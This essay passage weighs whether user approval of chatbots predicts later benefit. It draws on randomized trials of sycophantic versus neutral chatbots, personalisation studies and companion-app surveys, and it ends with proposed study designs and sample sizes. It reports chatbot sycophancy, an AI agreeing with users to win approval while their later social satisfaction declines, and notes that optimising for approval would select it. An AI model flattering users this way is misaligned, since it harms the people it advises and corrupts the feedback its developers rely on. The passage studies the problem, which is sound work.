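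After each conversation, people with the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful than the others did, felt better and were more likely to intend to follow its advice. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). Making the chatbot sycophantic therefore raised approval but lowered a later outcome, so a learner choosing between the two versions by approval would pick the one with the worse outcome on this measure.

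The difference is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. The researchers found no difference in how much time people spent with others or in their emotional wellbeing. They chose topics where agreement could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect in everyday use may be smaller.

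The study could easily have missed other effects, so its finding of no effect on wellbeing doesn't rule out a small one. It had about 340 people per group. By the usual rule, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with a single measurement takes 400 people per group, and detecting half that difference takes 1,600.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. Those who did were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was objective. A company could improve its proxy by asking about the advice itself, not just whether people liked the conversation.

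Following an AI's advice isn't proof of benefit either. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Sharma and colleagues report that neither that trial nor another randomised trial of sustained use found a discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing.

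Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Each person's chatbot had access to their earlier conversations, to their answers to a survey, or to no personal information. How useful and competent people thought the chatbot was, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A developer that compares this month's ratings with last month's could therefore mistake growing familiarity for an effect of its latest update. To avoid this, it would have to keep some users on the old version for comparison.

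### The case for trusting approval

Approval is still informative. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings should be especially reliable where people can check an answer quickly, as when a programmer runs code. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues classified, and less than 1% of these software conversations had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where users can rarely check the advice right away, the figure was about 8%.

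Defenders of approval can also point out that later outcomes are hard to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to artificial characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing. But people may turn to a chatbot because their friendships are failing, and they would then have lower wellbeing even if the chatbot helped. Only 37% of the participants answered the second survey, and the statistical correction used for this depends on assumptions about why people drop out.

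*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial that gave some students access to Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among those with the app. Without the control group, the researchers would have credited the app with the whole improvement. The trial shows that a chatbot designed for wellbeing can bring later benefits, but it doesn't show that users' ratings would identify the most helpful version.

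Benefits may also depend on whether people wanted the help. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The researchers assigned some people personal topics and others different topics, and let the rest talk about anything. Emotional support from AI was better only when people had chosen it, but it shifted their preferences about whom to talk to whether or not they had chosen it. A trial that assigns everyone a topic could therefore underestimate the benefit to people who seek support, while a survey of those people could overestimate the benefit to everyone else.

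These objections are a good reason to distrust simple comparisons between heavy users and other people, but they do not account for the results of Liang and colleagues or Ibrahim and colleagues, who assigned people to chatbots at random. On the present evidence, approval is a reasonable way to find failures that users can see, but a poor way to choose between two versions when one is simply more pleasant to talk to.

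### What a decisive study would measure

A better study would ask users which version of a model they wanted and what they planned to use it for, then randomly assign them to versions and keep each version unchanged for at least six months. Researchers could then compare users who got their choice with those who did not. With two versions, they could see whether the one with higher approval also benefited users more, but they would need dozens to estimate the action-level correlation.

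To test whether approval tracks later benefit, researchers would record every immediate rating, then contact a random sample of users later, including those who had stopped using the chatbot. For practical advice, they could check whether a booking existed or a customer had kept a product. For personal advice, they would need to ask about regret, loneliness and relationships. People cannot report false beliefs that they still hold, so independent assessors would have to check users' beliefs without knowing which version of the chatbot each person had used.

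The number of people needed depends on the harm:

| What the study should detect | Users per version |
|---|---|
| A difference of 0.2 standard deviations in wellbeing | 400 |
| The same difference among a vulnerable 2% of users | 20,000 |
| A rise in serious harm from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 users | 80,000 |

Deliberately recruiting vulnerable people would reduce the second figure, but researchers could not ethically give those people a chatbot expected to be harmful. Researchers could more easily compare versions that a company already planned to release.

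Only the large AI companies have enough users for the bigger studies. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed and carried out their own studies of Claude usage data. But conversations alone would not show what happened to people afterwards. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots could check in with users periodically. If a chatbot asked a random sample of people some months later how its advice had turned out, its developer would learn some of the missing outcomes. However, people who had stopped using it because of bad advice would be the least likely to answer.
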